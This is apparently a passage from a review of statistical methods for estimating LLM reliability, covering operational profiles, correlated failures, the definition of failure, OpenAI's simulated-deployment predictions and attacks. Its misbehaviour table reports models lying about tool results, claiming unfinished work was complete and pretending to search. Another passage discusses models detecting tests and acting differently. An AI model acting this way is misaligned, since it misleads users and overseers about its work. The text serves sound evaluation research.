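Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on two coding benchmarks (MBPP and DS-1000) and two reading benchmarks (BoolQ and RACE-H). They had no usage data, so they set the operational shares in proportion to benchmark size, which gave coding 14.9% and reading 85.1%. The last two columns show the published scores weighted by those shares, without a prior.

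| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted success | Ten tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% | 68% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 81% | 12% |

The study reports an expected success probability of about 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task for all four models, with GPT-4o in second place. But under the study's own scores and weights, GPT-4o would be last, at 0.68. The priors carry too little weight to explain the gap, so the published ranges are not a sound basis for comparing these models.

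The reported results of a simulation with a known success probability of 0.586 have a similar problem. With 1,900 test results and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's median estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582, and its widest 90% interval, 0.545 to 0.610, included the true value. With ten times as many results, the reported medians ranged from 0.578 to 0.580, but the 90% interval started at 0.583. A median cannot lie below the lower end of its 90% interval, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

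### Comparison with error bars and HiBayES

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare HIP-LLM with two earlier methods. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), published by Anthropic, treats benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population and calculates classical confidence intervals, with a correction for related questions. HiBayES (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, is a Bayesian model that also shares information between related tasks.

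| Method | Prior | Assumption about the operational profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | None | The benchmark represents use | Confidence interval for a score |
| HiBayES | One uninformative prior | The benchmark represents use | One distribution for the success probability |
| HIP-LLM | A set of priors | The assessor supplies the shares | A range of distributions, also for n future tasks |

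The assumed operational profile can affect a reliability estimate far more than sampling error does. For a score of 73% on 1,000 independent questions, Miller's method gives an error bar of plus or minus about three percentage points. If RACE-H's share of reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success probability on reading falls from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls only from 89% to 85%, because its two reading scores are similar.

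HIP-LLM allows the assessor to make this correction, but its main experiments also use benchmark sizes as the profile. None of its four benchmarks tests writing or practical guidance, so changing the weights would still leave out these uses, which together make up more than half of ChatGPT messages.

### Why each task needs a fresh session

The formula pⁿ requires tasks to be independent. HIP-LLM therefore counts a whole task as one trial, even if it takes several prompts, and assumes that the user starts each task in a new chat with no memory of earlier chats, though many people don't use chatbots this way.

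To test the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran 300 BoolQ questions in one session, which accumulated about 201 kilobytes of text. They then represented stronger memory by raising the assumed success probability on BoolQ from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and the overall estimates shifted smoothly. Raising this probability doesn't test the independence assumption, because it changes how often the model succeeds, not how failures cluster. Suppose one session in ten starts with a misunderstanding that ruins every answer, and the others go perfectly. The success probability per task is 90%, but the chance of ten successes in a row within a session is also 90%, not the 35% that assuming independence gives.

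Failures can also become more likely as a session continues. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tracks the share of conversations still free of failure after each minute. Some recordings end early because the audio runs out or the model reaches its memory limit. The study counts these as failure-free only until they end, since they might have failed later. Developers can read the reliability of a long conversation from the resulting curve, whereas tests of only the first minute would overstate it.

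Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, depart furthest from the assumption that failures are independent. A run can include hundreds of steps that read or change files, so one mistake affects the input to later steps. If 200 steps each failed independently with a probability of 0.1%, the run would succeed 82% of the time. But an agent may repair an early mistake or build on it, so the true success rate could be higher or lower. Testing whole runs avoids assuming that steps fail independently, but it would then take about 3,000 whole runs without a failure to claim a failure probability below 10^-3 at 95% confidence.

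### What counts as a failure

A reliability claim about open-ended answers depends on who judges them and by what rule. Even for code, which automated tests can judge, the rule for counting a success can vary. HIP-LLM's study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each MBPP task and counted a success if any attempt passed. The success rate rose only from 47.1% with one attempt to 49.4% with three. It would have risen to 85% if the attempts had failed independently, so the model evidently kept failing on the same tasks.

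*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions of an unsafe answer. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest also includes gibberish. The ratio between two models' failure probabilities changes with the definition. The study collected 9,000 answers per model, but from only 90 prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how models respond to other requests.

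Judges who see only the transcript can miss failures. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 45 of 194 conversations (about 23%) failed, and most of these failures were apparent only from the transcript together with the user's note about the outcome. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that newer models had reduced the failure rate from 41.7% to under 10%, but that users still gave no visible sign of a problem in the vast majority of the remaining failures. Complaints and low ratings are therefore a poor way to count failures.

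### Predicting failure rates from real conversations

Developers can avoid relying on benchmarks by testing a new model on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took random conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations.

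This also makes it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its probability of failure on a benchmark question may not hold when a user asks the same question.

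The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which would be the forecast if nothing changed.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Predecessor's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
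| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Using a search tool as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

For disallowed content across three releases, the predictions were right about the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 7 of the 13. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming the predecessor's rates. The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, although it finalized the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

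An assessor who used the predictions as upper bounds would have been wrong in 12 of the 20 categories. Multiplying the predictions by 3.6 would have given valid upper bounds for every category except the calculator trick, whose rate was 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

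These comparisons also depend on the checking model. If it misses the same failures before and after release, the predicted and observed rates can agree while both are too low. The data exclude file attachments, company accounts and Codex, so they don't support claims about those uses.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because old chats contain little work by agents.

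Agents are also harder to simulate, because a new model may call tools that the old conversation never used. Williams and colleagues used another model to generate the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

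### Failures nobody has seen yet

These predictions cover known kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search would find any that appeared ten times. Ten kinds just below that limit could together still affect almost 0.03% of replies.

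*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that a system's next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far. The method extends the Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds of input and updates the limit after each test. Like a sequential drift test, it remains valid whenever the developers stop testing. On records of real coding agents, it gave lower limits than a standard Good–Turing bound.

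The basic guarantee requires independent tasks drawn from the operational profile, though Li and colleagues extend it to a different test profile and to imperfect automatic labels. The limit also depends on what counts as a new failure. If developers treat all invented citations as one kind of failure, then once one has been found, later ones no longer count toward the total, even if the model keeps inventing them. A low limit therefore means few new kinds of failure, but λ can still be high.

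### Users who adapt to the model

A better language model changes what people ask for, whereas a road camera has no effect on who walks past it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, and exceeded 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

An improved model can therefore fail its users more often. Suppose a new version reduces the failure probability for coding from 30% to 20%. With the manager's old mix of tasks, the overall failure probability would fall from 5.4% to 4.9%. But if the manager is impressed and uses the model for 50% writing, 20% factual questions and 30% coding, the overall failure probability would rise to 9%.

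Developers can't predict such a change from real conversations with the old model. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show robustness to a large change in a model's capabilities. Developers can estimate the new profile from a limited release, but it may keep changing as users learn what the model is good at. Developers can also state λ for each kind of task, so that users can weight the values by their own mix of tasks.

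### Users who look for failures

An attacker has no fixed operational profile, because they look for requests that make the model fail and then repeat them. A request that works once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Once an attacker finds a request that always works, it no longer matters how often ordinary users send it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore treat resistance to attack as a security question, which requires assumptions about the attacker, and limit HIP-LLM to ordinary use.

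Developers also cannot convert results from difficult prompts into rates for ordinary use, because the ratio between the two varies by topic. On prompts chosen because they had caused failures before, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of those about violence and 5.7% of those about hate. The rate for violence was about 1,200 times the rate in real conversations, and the rate for hate was about 150 times. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts but gave them in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

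An overall λ can still include attacks if the assessor can put an upper limit on their share of requests. If at most 0.1% of requests are attacks, they add at most 10^-3 to λ, even if all of them succeed. This limit is useful for predicting the number of incidents, but not where a single successful attack is unacceptable. In that case, the assessor can only report what particular testers failed to achieve with stated time, access and attempts. A new method of attack can make that evidence obsolete even if the model hasn't changed.
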